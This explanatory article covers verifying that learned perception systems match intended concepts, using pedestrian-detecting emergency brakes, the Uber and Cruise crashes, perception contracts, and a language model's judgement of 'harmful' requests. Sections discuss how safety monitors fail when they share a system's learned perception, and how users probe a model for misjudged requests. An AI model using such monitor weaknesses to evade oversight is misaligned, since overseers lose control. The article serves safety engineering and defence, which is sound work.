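# Verifying that a learned system's concepts match the intended human concepts

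## What does it mean for a system's concept to match the intended one?

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from a programmer's rules. Many such systems sort what they encounter into classes (pedestrian or not, harmful or not), and people then write safety rules using those classes. Verifying a learned concept means checking that the system sorts cases as the people who wrote the rule intended, across the situations where the rule has to hold. The subject draws on machine learning, the engineering practice of writing requirements, and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

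An automatic emergency brake might follow the rule "if a pedestrian is in the car's path and a collision is near, brake". The car's camera records brightness and colour at each pixel, and its radar records echoes. Neither instrument has an output for "pedestrian", so a trained component has to infer from the readings whether one is there, and the rule protects only the people this component correctly recognises as pedestrians.

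The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested three 2023 models at 25 mph with an adult-sized dummy crossing the track. It reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, arranged like those on road workers' outfits. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one. IIHS does not know why the other two cars struggled. They may have detected the dummy but failed at a later step, so the result is strong evidence of a mismatch but doesn't show where it occurs.

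### Notation

Let $s$ be the true state, meaning the facts that bear on the rule, such as who is on the road, where they are, and how fast they are moving. Let $e$ be the environment, meaning everything else that affects what the sensors pick up, including light, weather, camera faults and, for this rule, the dummy's clothes. The sensor $g$ produces a reading $g(s,e)$, such as an image, and a trained function $h$ turns the reading into a judgement. "Perception" means the whole chain from situation to judgement, $h(g(s,e))$.

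The intended concept $c^*$ assigns each true state $s$ the answer the rule's authors intended. It depends on $s$ alone, because changing clothes doesn't change whether someone is a pedestrian. The learned concept is the classification that $h(g(s,e))$ produces, which can also change with $e$. For example, in IIHS tests with the dummy in white and the headlights on low beam, the Honda cut its speed by 0% on an unlit track, 95% with 10 lux of added light and 62% with 20 lux, although the intended answer was "pedestrian" in all three cases.

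If two situations produce the same sensor reading but have different intended answers, no $h$ can get both right. For example, a camera may record the same image whether a child is completely hidden behind a parked van or the space behind the van is empty. Whether the system's concept matches the intended one therefore depends on the sensors as well as the trained part.

The remaining piece is the operating domain $O$, the set of situations in which the system is meant to work and the specification (the precise statement of what the system must or must not bring about) must hold. One example comes from a crash report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, on a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. Uber allowed the car to operate at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads other than highways, in any lighting and in most weather except heavy rain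 and snow. Software kept the car from driving itself off the mapped routes, but the human operator was responsible for staying within the weather limits. Restricting the domain makes a match easier to claim, but it doesn't make anyone safer if the restrictions aren't enforced.

In March 2018 the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. All of these conditions were within the domain. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the system switched several times between classing her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, and the NTSB's timeline does not show it classing her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quoted the agency's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, the software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk,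 but it might still have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian.

### Three strengths of match

The most demanding definition asks for agreement everywhere:

$$h(g(s,e)) = c^*(s) \quad \text{for every } (s,e) \text{ in } O.$$

A weaker one tolerates rare errors. Fix a probability distribution $P$ over the situations in $O$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and require

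$$\Pr_{(s,e)\sim P}\left[\,h(g(s,e)) = c^*(s)\,\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The third definition allows errors, however frequent, as long as they are harmless. Wherever the system's judgement differs from $c^*(s)$, the outcome must receive the same grade under the specification as it would have if the judgement had been correct.

Exact agreement implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose $O$ contains 10,000 equally likely situations and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so up to ten errors are allowed. Detector A makes five errors, each time missing a road worker in reflective strips who is standing close ahead in the car's lane. Detector B makes 300 errors, each time missing people on the far side of a crash barrier, for whom the car wouldn't brake even if it detected them. Detector C makes three errors of the same kind as B's.

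| Detector | Errors | Agrees in every situation | Agrees with probability at least 0.999 | Errors cannot change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | Yes (0.9995) | No |
| B | 300 | No | No (0.97) | Yes |
| C | 3 | No | Yes (0.9997) | Yes |

By accuracy A beats B easily, and A is the one that runs people over.

The probabilistic definition also depends heavily on $P$. Suppose those five are the only situations in $O$ with a worker in strips, and the car is then sent to a night-time road-works site where such workers make up a fifth of the encounters. A's agreement drops to 80%, although the detector has not changed. Averages over real traffic also hide failures concentrated in particular conditions. Earlier IIHS research found that these brakes reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

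Which errors are harmless depends on the rest of the system. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) shows two misclassifications by a neural network used for perception in an emergency braking system, and marks one "not of concern" and the other "a real hazard". In the Tempe crash, classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle might have been harmless if the car had tracked every moving object in the same way. But Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history each time its class changed, so a change of label could spoil the prediction of where the pedestrian was going.

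False alarms need the same scrutiny. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain stop signs. It returns 400 images, and 190 of them contain stop signs, so it has found 95% of the signs but more than half of its results are wrong. If people vet the 400 images before using them as training data, removing the false alarms is merely tedious. In a moving car, each false alarm causes a needless stop, and the driver behind may not expect it. The error rates are the same in both uses, so error rates alone can't show whether the match is good enough.

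### Agreement about cases and agreement inside

All three definitions concern which situations fall under the concept. They leave open what happens inside the system, which some researchers think is the essential thing. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether a person and a machine understand each other should be judged by whether they share a conceptual structure, not just by performance in language. The paper uses a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language call out "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and nothing in the speaker's behaviour shows which.

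That ambiguity doesn't matter for a braking system. Wherever there is an undetached part of a pedestrian, there is a pedestrian, so a system that stops for one will stop for the other. The worrying ambiguities are those where two concepts agree on every case so far but differ on a later one. Rane and colleagues also give the example of young children, who judge that a tall thin glass holds more liquid than a short wide one even when the quantities are equal. A child and an adult could agree about "more" for as long as all the glasses had the same shape.

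Inner structure therefore matters to verification mainly as imperfect evidence about untested cases. Rane and colleagues themselves caution that having representations similar to human ones does not guarantee that a model uses the concepts as people do.

### Borderline cases and disagreement

People who label thousands of street photographs soon find states for which $c^*$ has no answer, though we have assumed so far that it always has one. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), a set of annotations for 5,000 street images, counts people who are walking, running or standing as pedestrians and puts riders, seated people and people in unusual postures in separate classes. Its annotators marked posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as "ignore regions", where a detection does not count as a mistake. The rules of *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video,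 likewise neither penalise nor reward an algorithm for following a seated person or a reflection, but they still count a person who squats briefly to pick something up as a pedestrian.

The word "pedestrian" can stand for different concepts in different documents. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) classifies a person in a wheelchair as a rider, whereas Berry quotes a proposed requirement under which a pedestrian detector must find pedestrians "on foot, on a scooter and on a wheelchair". Neither definition is wrong, but a proof that used the first would not apply to a rule that meant the second.

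The natural fix is to let $c^*$ take three values: yes, no and undetermined. The definitions of match then apply only where the answer is yes or no. When the people who wrote a rule disagree about a kind of case, they can decide on an answer ("wheelchair users count") or leave it undetermined. If they leave it undetermined, they still have to choose whether to accept either judgement from the system or require the cautious one.

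Not every awkward case should be classed as "undetermined". In the older Caltech dataset, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, ignore regions include areas where the annotator cannot tell whether a person is present. A person either is or isn't there, so only the label is undetermined. A poster is definitely not an instance of the concept. For an emergency brake, a man sitting in the road is about as definite an instance as there could be, yet a pedestrian benchmark with these scoring rules ignores whether a detector finds him. The scoring is reasonable for comparing detectors, but if a brake's designer copied it into $c^*$, failing to detect the man would not count as an error, even if the failure killed him.

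A match is also easier to achieve when the undetermined region is larger. CityPersons, for example, has 13,172 ignore regions beside 35,016 people. The labels are also a fallible record of what people meant. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that one dataset's class for distant groups of people included reflections on car bodies, figures on posters and passengers behind bus windows.

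### Verification, validation and pixels

To verify a system is to show that it satisfies its written specification. To validate it is to show that a system which satisfies the specification does what people wanted of it in the world. Berry sets out the connection with a formula from the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson:

$$D, S \vdash R.$$

$D$ stands for assumptions about the world, $S$ for the specification of the system and $R$ for what people require. The formula means that $D$ and $S$ together entail $R$. Whether code implements $S$ can sometimes be settled by logic. But $D$ and $R$ are about the world, so whether the system gives people what they require is an empirical question, even though the formula is written in logic. For a learned system, $D$ must include the assumption that the training data are true and representative, which no theorem about the code can prove.

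The gap shows most clearly in proofs about images. A common property to prove is robustness: given an image $x$ and a small distance $\delta$,

$$h(x') = h(x) \quad \text{for every image } x' \text{ within distance } \delta \text{ of } x.$$

This is a precise statement about pixels, and for some networks a computer can prove it. But it doesn't establish that $h(x)$ is right, since a network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would satisfy it. It also covers the wrong neighbourhood of images. Putting reflective strips on a dummy leaves the true state unchanged but changes many pixels by a large amount, so the altered image may lie far outside the distance $\delta$.

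Turning a property of pixels into a property of pedestrians requires knowing which readings pedestrians can produce, that is, the set of all $g(s,e)$ with $c^*(s)$ = yes and $(s,e)$ in $O$. Nobody has a formula for that set. Seshia proposes varying the scene instead of the pixels. A renderer, a program that draws an image from a description of a scene, replaces the camera, and the property to check is that similar scenes get similar answers. This property is much closer to the concept, but someone must still validate the renderer against real cameras, and the system can still give similar scenes the same wrong answer.

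Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) consider the property hard to write for a component that tells humans from other objects, and perhaps impossible where the task amounts to a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. They advise specifying the behaviour of the entire system instead, for instance that a car keeps a minimum distance from any object while it moves. That requirement mentions neither the learned component nor pedestrians, but leaving out pedestrians works only as long as the rule can treat all objects alike.

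### A language model and the word "harmful"

Some rules cannot be stated without the contested word, such as "harmful" in the rule that a language model must refuse harmful requests. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, counts conversing in natural language, along with recognising objects, among the perceptual tasks that are hard to specify formally, and the notation fits this case with little difficulty. The true state $s$ contains what the person asks for, who is asking, and what they will do with the answer. The environment $e$ contains incidental details such as the language, the spelling, and whether the request is a plain question or part of a story. The reading $g(s,e)$ is the text and context that reach the model, $h$ is the model's judgement, and $c^*(s)$ is the answer that the rule's writers would stand by.

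The three strengths also keep their meaning here. Exact agreement covers every request in the operating domain. Probabilistic agreement needs a stated distribution of requests, which is less reliable than a distribution of traffic because some users will search for requests that the model gets wrong and send them repeatedly. An error is harmless if, for example, the model wrongly passes a dangerous request but lacks the knowledge to answer it.

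"Harmful" is harder to check than "pedestrian" for two reasons. First, a nurse and a would-be poisoner can type exactly the same question about a fatal dose. The model then receives identical inputs, though the intended answers may differ, and no amount of training will separate them. The people who wrote the rule can redefine $c^*$ over what the model is able to see, but that changes the rule. Second, an engineer testing the brake can confirm that a dummy is standing on the track, whereas "harmful" can be checked only against the judgement of people. They disagree about many more cases of harm than of pedestrians, so the undetermined region may include a large share of the requests that the rule exists to handle.

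## Why does a guarantee about outcomes need a guarantee about perception?

An emergency brake decides many times a second whether to act, and each action changes what reaches its sensors next. Engineers call such a system a closed loop. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the loop as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. With a subscript $t$ to count the steps, one turn of it is

$$\hat s_t = h(g(s_t,e_t)), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t,u_t,w_t).$$

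The sensor $g$ and the trained function $h$ work as before, except that $h$ now produces an estimate $\hat s_t$ of the whole state (the positions and speeds of nearby people and vehicles) instead of a single yes or no. The controller $\pi$ picks an action $u_t$ from that estimate. The function $f$ gives the next true state from the current true state, the action, and $w_t$, which represents other people's actions and changes in road conditions until then.

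A controller chooses each action using an estimate of the state, but the action's consequences depend on the true state. A proof about the controller alone can show that each action would be safe if the estimate were correct, but not that it is safe in the world.

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards someone standing still in its lane, and its brakes take 7 m/s off its speed every second. It needs $20^2/(2\times 7) = 28.6$ metres to stop. It makes ten decisions a second and covers 2 metres between decisions, so its controller brakes to a standstill once the estimated distance falls below 30.6 metres. If the estimates are correct, this controller provably never hits the person. If the estimates are 5 metres too long, braking starts when the person is actually about 25 metres away, and the car hits them at roughly 16 mph. If the person is missing from the estimate, the car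 doesn't brake at all. The proof is still valid in both cases, because it applies only when the person is where the estimate places them.

### The condition on perception

Let $S$ be a set of states that count as safe, for instance those in which the car could still stop before reaching the person. The aim is to start in $S$ and never leave it. Rueß and Burton work backwards from $S$ with a tool from program verification called the weakest precondition. Of all the conditions on a program's input that guarantee a given result, this is the one that excludes the fewest inputs. For the controller of a closed loop, they arrive at

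$$(\forall x \in S)\;\; \mathit{perception}(x) \in wp(\mathit{controller})(S).$$

The part in brackets means "for every situation $x$ that is currently safe". The term $\mathit{perception}(x)$ is the estimate the perception component produces in that situation, and $wp(\mathit{controller})(S)$ is the set of estimates from which the controller's action leaves the world in $S$. The symbol $\in$ means the estimate must belong to that set.

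In a footnote, Rueß and Burton point out that $x$ is a situation in the world, while the set on the right contains estimates. The point deserves more than a footnote, because $x$ does not appear on the right at all. A perception component that produced one fixed member of the set in every situation would therefore satisfy the formula. "Empty road" is such a member if one works out the controller's effect from the estimate, because driving on along an empty road is safe. The formula does its job only if the set of acceptable estimates varies with the true state:

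$$W(s) = \{\hat s : f(s,\pi(\hat s),w) \in S \text{ for every possible } w\},$$

$$h(g(s,e)) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every } (s,e) \text{ in } O \text{ with } s \in S.$$

Here $W(s)$ contains every estimate that would lead the controller to an action that is safe in the state the world is really in. If the condition holds, safety follows one step at a time. The loop starts in $S$, an acceptable estimate keeps it in $S$ for the next step, and the same reasoning then applies again, for as long as the system stays inside its operating domain $O$. (A perception contract is a bound on the estimates that engineers can check more easily and that is strong enough to imply this condition.)

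The condition is much weaker than accuracy. When the person is 29 metres ahead, the car has to start braking now, so any estimate below 30.6 metres is acceptable. An estimate of 12 metres does no harm to the person ahead despite being badly wrong, but an estimate of 31 metres makes the collision unavoidable even though it is only 2 metres off. When the person is 100 metres ahead, any estimate is acceptable for now. If $S$ also covers the car behind, an estimate of 12 metres is no longer acceptable, because it would cause a needless emergency stop.

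The condition is necessary as well as sufficient if $S$ is as large as possible, meaning that outside $S$ no later action can rule out the harm. This is true in the braking example. A car travelling at 20 m/s that is 27 metres from a standing person has left $S$, and the person will be hit unless they move or are lucky.

The condition also ties the evidence about perception to one controller. An engineer who replaces the controller can keep the old evidence if the new set of acceptable estimates contains the old one. (Rueß and Burton print this inclusion the other way round, which would permit a new controller that tolerates fewer estimates.) A controller that brakes more gently, for instance, needs more room, so a distance error that used to be harmless may no longer be, even though the detector hasn't changed. Rueß and Burton describe all this as initial ideas that still need stress-testing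 on real systems. Computing $W(s)$ is far harder for city traffic than for one person standing in a lane.

### From single errors to a whole drive

Few perception components will meet the condition in every situation, so a practical guarantee has to allow some failures. Let a failure at step $t$ mean that the loop is still in $S$ but the estimate lies outside $W(s_t)$. If the probability of this is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, on the states that the system actually visits, then over $T$ steps

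$$\Pr[\text{at least one failure}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[\text{failure at step } t] \;\le\; T\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is 0.1. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds. So if a perception component is acceptable 99.99% of the time, we can conclude only that the probability of a dangerous error during a 100-second drive is at most 10%.

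The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the exact figure would be 0.095, only slightly below the bound. The gap is larger when failures come in runs. A detector might miss someone at the kerb for ten seconds, while that person could step out but doesn't, and this would count as a hundred failures. If all failures came in runs of that length, the chance of any failure in a drive would be closer to 0.001. But an engineer needs evidence about how the errors cluster before claiming the lower figure.

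Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars, or around $10^{-7}$ per hour, and argue that public opinion may force a stricter one. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the bound would give $10^{-7}$ only if $\varepsilon$ were about $3\times 10^{-12}$. Most failures don't kill anyone, so the real requirement is looser. Still, no plausible improvement in a detector would close a gap this large, and designers get further by giving the controller wider margins, which enlarge $W(s)$ and make dangerous errors harmless.

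A detector's score on a fixed set of images can't substitute for $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ applies to the situations that this car reaches with this detector and this controller. Careful human drivers are rarely 20 metres from a pedestrian at 45 mph, so footage of their driving contains few such views. A car that brakes late does reach that situation, and its detector then has to work on images unlike those it was scored on.

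Footage from a car with perfect perception would give the right probability of a first error by a car with learned perception, but only if every deviation counts as an error. The two cars drive identically until their perception first differs, and real estimates of distance are always slightly off. Even small, harmless errors change the braking a little, which puts the car in a slightly different place, and the two drives soon diverge.

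Scoring is also a problem. A benchmark that grades distance estimates by the size of their error would penalise the 12-metre estimate heavily and the 31-metre one only slightly, even though the 31-metre estimate is more dangerous for the person in the road. Engineers can't solve this by collecting images until they have covered everything, either. Rueß and Burton describe dividing the operating domain by $n$ yes-or-no features (rain or no rain, night or day) and sampling from each of the $2^n$ combinations, but forty features give more than a trillion combinations. They judge both this method and sampling from the domain's assumed distribution prohibitively expensive for many domains of interest.

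### Monitors that use learned perception

Perhaps nobody needs to prove anything about the learned component if a reliable monitor can overrule it. Rueß and Burton describe a design in which the learned component proposes an action, a conventionally programmed monitor checks it against the safety rules, and a switch hands control to a simpler system if the action fails the check. They write that this takes the learned component off the safety-critical path.

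A monitor can catch perception errors only if it has its own way of finding out the state of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of knowledge that any monitor needs. Its domain model covers how things behave in general, such as how quickly a car can stop on a wet road, and engineers can write and verify it by hand. Its local model covers what is around the car at this moment. If the local model comes from learned perception, the monitor calculates whether the action is safe in the estimated state $\hat s$, which the proof about the controller already covers. A controller with such a proof will pass every check, even when a pedestrian is missing from the estimate.

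Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published safety layers for cars. One is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. Its rules support proofs, but in the designs Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, it relies on the same perception of the road as the system it supervises. They raise the same problem for a language model that might treat people differently by race even though its data omit race. A monitor for this bias also lacks data on race, so it may need a learned component to infer race, and someone then has to show that the component does so correctly.

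The most obvious way to depend less on any one learned component is to give the monitor different sensors or a separately trained network, so that it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the system it monitors. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of detectors tend to be more reliable than single ones, but they call multiplying the failure rates simplistic, because some situations are hard for every detector. Suppose half of each detector's failures come from situations that defeat both. They then fail together at least once in 20,000 cases, 5,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. Nobody has a feasible way to test for independence at failure rates this low.

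Defence in depth allows for this by adding a last layer that doesn't use learning. This design is based on nuclear power stations, which have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a very high standard. For a car, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a main driving system, a separate learned safety system, and a conventional emergency brake. If the main system classified something ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstruction and stop the car violently. The safety system, which doesn't try to identify the object either, could change lanes well before that. It is there to make emergency braking rare, and it only has to be reasonably good because the claim of safety rests on the emergency brake alone.

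They also suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into very narrow "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple backup. The backup might be forward-looking radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, or, on a motorway, a camera with conventional image processing that looks further ahead and slows the car. The system still has to recognise which micro-ODD the car is in, but this is an easier perception task. Telling a motorway from a traffic jam may be possible without learning, or with a learned component simple enough to trust.

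Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that methods for making learned perception trustworthy are not yet an adequate basis for an assured picture of the surroundings, and that the choice for now is between crude guards that can be verified and guards that drive well but can't be.

### Counting crashes, or sensing something simpler

In principle, a developer can limit the plausible risk of crashes without a guarantee about perception, by driving a fleet for long enough under the conditions that matter and measuring its crash rate. The crash rate also reflects faults in the controller and in brake maintenance, which a perception guarantee doesn't cover.

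The difficulty lies in "long enough" and "the conditions that matter". According to the NTSB, Uber's test fleet had driven the route of the fatal Tempe crash about 50,000 times beforehand. A report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator states that the company, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had driven more than five million miles before a pedestrian was hurt in a crash involving one of its cars. Neither record included an earlier pedestrian injury that could have served as a warning, and showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take a record of roughly a billion hours. A crash rate also applies only to the software, streets and weather under which it was measured. Extending it to next month's software requires an argument that nothing relevant has changed, and for a system like this, much of that argument will concern perception.

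Outcome data support longer predictions when combined with evidence about the process. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for $n$ hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for another $n$ hours without failure are roughly even. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no faults, the same record supports a prediction of about $10n$ further hours. For conventional software, that confidence comes from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby think most learned components can't be understood in this way. A guarantee about perception would help provide the missing confidence.

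The other option is to replace learned perception with a sensor that measures some simpler physical quantity. This works very well where it is possible. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a particular block of airspace, and a conventional navigation system can check its position and steer it back. Because an instrument measures position directly, nobody has to verify a concept. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track so that it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians.

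On ordinary roads the simple quantity would be the distance to whatever is ahead. Tests prompted by the Tempe crash offer some support for relying on it, but they are better evidence for an independent second layer than for doing without recognition, because the braking system tested can detect pedestrians and cyclists. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with this system, which Uber switched off during its own testing because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The factory system either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

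Bloomfield and Rushby list further limits. A forward-looking brake addresses only some of the 37 categories in one classification of crashes by human drivers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency brakes had some effect against rear-end collisions and none against cars crossing at junctions. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews, and no distance sensor can recognise a fire scene. Simple sensors also give false readings. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that produce false radar echoes, and a brake that reacts to every echo would stop cars for no reason.

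Bloomfield and Rushby also report a more hopeful argument, that crashes have many causes but a car has few options in the last second before one. It can brake or swerve, so a guard may not need to identify why a collision is near. That is plausible for a moving car with something solid in front of it. But someone still has to show that the guard will always choose the right response. In the Cruise crash, stopping was right, but the car then moved off again.

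### Two crashes

In Tempe, recognition failed first, when the system gave the woman the series of wrong labels described earlier. The sensors weren't at fault. Radar detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

The software also failed to predict her movement, and this contributed more to the collision. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it classed her as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the neighbouring lane. The car was nearly 50 metres away. At its own braking limit, it needed between 28 and 42 metres to stop, depending on how gradually the brakes came on. A prediction that the "bicycle" was crossing the road would have saved her, even with the wrong label. That estimate would have been inside $W(s)$.

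With 1.2 seconds to go, the software predicted that she would be in the car's path. Uber had programmed the planning software to hold back hard braking for one second in such an emergency, and then to brake at its full limit only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit her at 39 mph. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. The fault in planning was thus partly a response to unreliable perception. The designers didn't trust the detector enough to let it trigger hard braking immediately, and they left emergencies to the human operator.

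That operator was watching a programme on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors. A perception guarantee would not have kept her off her phone, but she was there because everyone knew the software was unfinished. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and to brake even when braking would only soften an impact. It also phased out the delay and left the Volvo's own automatic braking switched on. These changes make a wrong label less dangerous even if the labels become no more accurate.

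The San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023 had two stages, one before the Cruise car struck the pedestrian and one after. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired to analyse the causes, produced the technical findings. It worked from Cruise's records and interviews with Cruise staff, so its analysis doesn't have the standing of an official investigation such as the NTSB's. Exponent found several contributing factors and declined to name a single root cause.

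A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise software had correctly classed her as a pedestrian and tracked her for more than half a minute, until shortly after the Nissan struck her. It also checked whether her path or the Nissan's would conflict with the car's own. It did not consider that the Nissan and the woman might collide, which is a gap in prediction and planning. Carrier Management (2024) reported Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. That may be so, but the car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and it was still travelling at about 18 mph one second before impact. A rule to slow down whenever there is a collision in the next lane would not have required forecasting where she would land.

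After the impact, the car's perception failed. Most of the woman's body was below the view of the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and the software lost track of where she was. Cruise stated that the car had mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet to reach the kerb, dragging her underneath. It had also misjudged its own position, since it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

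The planner did what its designers intended for the state it had been given: a minor knock on the side, nobody underneath, and a kerb still to reach. Pulling over in that state is a sensible safety measure, and a proof that it is safe could have been valid. But someone was in fact under the car, so the only acceptable action was to stay still. The sensors were not entirely to blame, because one of the car's left-hand cameras recorded the dragging and the software failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

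Cruise could have avoided this particular failure by having its cars stay put after any impact until a person had checked, a rule that requires almost no recognition. But cars would then stand in live traffic after every trivial bump, sometimes in the way of an ambulance. To avoid this, the car must be able to tell a trivial bump from one that has left somebody underneath it.

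## How is a safety requirement turned into a checkable requirement on perception?

A closed loop stays safe if every estimate lies in $W(s)$, the set of estimates that lead the controller to an action that is safe in the true state $s$. This condition is hard to check directly because an engineer would have to work out $W(s)$ for every state and then show that a network with millions of parameters, fed by a camera in all sorts of weather, never produces an estimate outside it. Researchers therefore model and analyse the controller and the vehicle by conventional methods, and handle the camera and the network separately, mostly with data.

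The logic behind the split is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Write $\langle A, K, R\rangle$ for the claim that whenever component $K$ is part of a system that satisfies the assumption $A$, the system also meets the requirement $R$. Let $K$ be the controller together with the vehicle's motion, and $V$ the sensor together with the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the simplest rule of this kind:

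$$\frac{\langle A,K,R\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true},V,A\rangle}{\langle \text{true},\,K\,\|\,V,\,R\rangle}$$

The two claims above the line together imply the one below it. "True" means that no assumption is needed, and $K\,\|\,V$ means the two components running together. For example, suppose a car always stops in time if its distance estimates are never more than 2 metres too long. Showing that the estimates stay within this limit then proves that the car always stops in time. The assumption $A$ is a requirement on perception, stated in metres instead of pixels. $A$ is difficult to choose because it must be strict enough to make the first claim true but loose enough for a real network to satisfy the second.

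### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a choice of $A$ that gives, for each true state $s$, a set $M(s)$ of permitted estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions. With $S$ for the set of safe states and $E'$ for the environments the contract covers, they are

$$\text{conformance:}\quad h(g(s,e)) \in M(s) \quad\text{for every } s\in S,\ e\in E',$$

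$$\text{correctness:}\quad f(s,\pi(\hat s)) \in S \quad\text{for every } s\in S,\ \hat s\in M(s).$$

Conformance means the perception system's actual estimates stay inside the contract. Correctness means any estimate inside the contract keeps the system safe for one more step, so the set of estimates the contract allows, $M(s)$, must lie within the set of safe estimates, $W(s)$.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built such contracts for a simulated lane-keeping car. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a camera image, and further processing uses them to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. A standard controller computes the steering angle from those two numbers.

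The researchers first run the perception system on simulated images for which they know the car's true position. They divide the states into regions and, for each region, fit a linear function from the true value to the average estimate. This average becomes the centre of $M(s)$. They then analyse the controller's code to find which estimates would be unsafe in each state, and enlarge $M(s)$ around its centre as far as they can without including any unsafe estimates. Finally, they replace the network with $M$ and verify the resulting program with CBMC, a tool that checks code for violations of a stated property.

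A simpler car shows how the widths come out. Suppose the car is $d$ metres to the right of the lane centre, moves back by half its estimated offset at each step, and must stay within 1 metre of the centre. Then $d_{t+1} = d_t - \tfrac12 \hat d_t$, and an estimate is acceptable if

$$2(d-1) \le \hat d \le 2(d+1).$$

In the middle of the lane, any estimate from $-2$ to $2$ metres is acceptable. At the right-hand edge the acceptable range is 0 to 4 metres, so the estimate can be far too large as long as it doesn't put the car left of the centre. Suppose the network's estimates average $0.8d + 0.1$. The widest acceptable interval centred on that average is $0.1 \pm 1.9$ in the middle, $0.9 \pm 0.9$ at the right-hand edge and $-0.7 \pm 0.7$ at the left-hand edge. An estimate of 2 metres at the right-hand edge would be harmless, but it breaks the contract, because the interval has to be centred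 on the average and so ends at 1.8 metres.

Hsieh and colleagues prove only the correctness half of such a contract, which concerns the controller's code and a model of how the car moves, both of which are available to analyse. They don't try to prove that the network conforms to the contract, because nobody has a mathematical description of how light and road surface determine the pixels, so they measure conformance on simulated images. The match between contract and network exceeded 90% in some conditions but was much less accurate in other parts of the state space, which they attribute to the strict requirement that the car remain in the safe set at every step.

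Even a 90% match leaves a large gap in the argument, because the proof covers only drives on which every estimate lies inside the contract. An estimate outside the contract doesn't necessarily cause a crash, since $M(s)$ is usually smaller than $W(s)$. The method provides a proof about an idealised car and a map of the conditions in which the real car departs from it. Hsieh and colleagues suggest using the map to find difficult cases and to decide where the car should be allowed to drive.

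### Correcting the estimate while driving

A contract takes the true state as its input, and the true state is exactly what a car on the road doesn't have. Miao and colleagues therefore use it backwards. For an estimate $\hat s$, they consider the set of true states that could have produced it,

$$M^{-1}(\hat s) = \{s : \hat s \in M(s)\},$$

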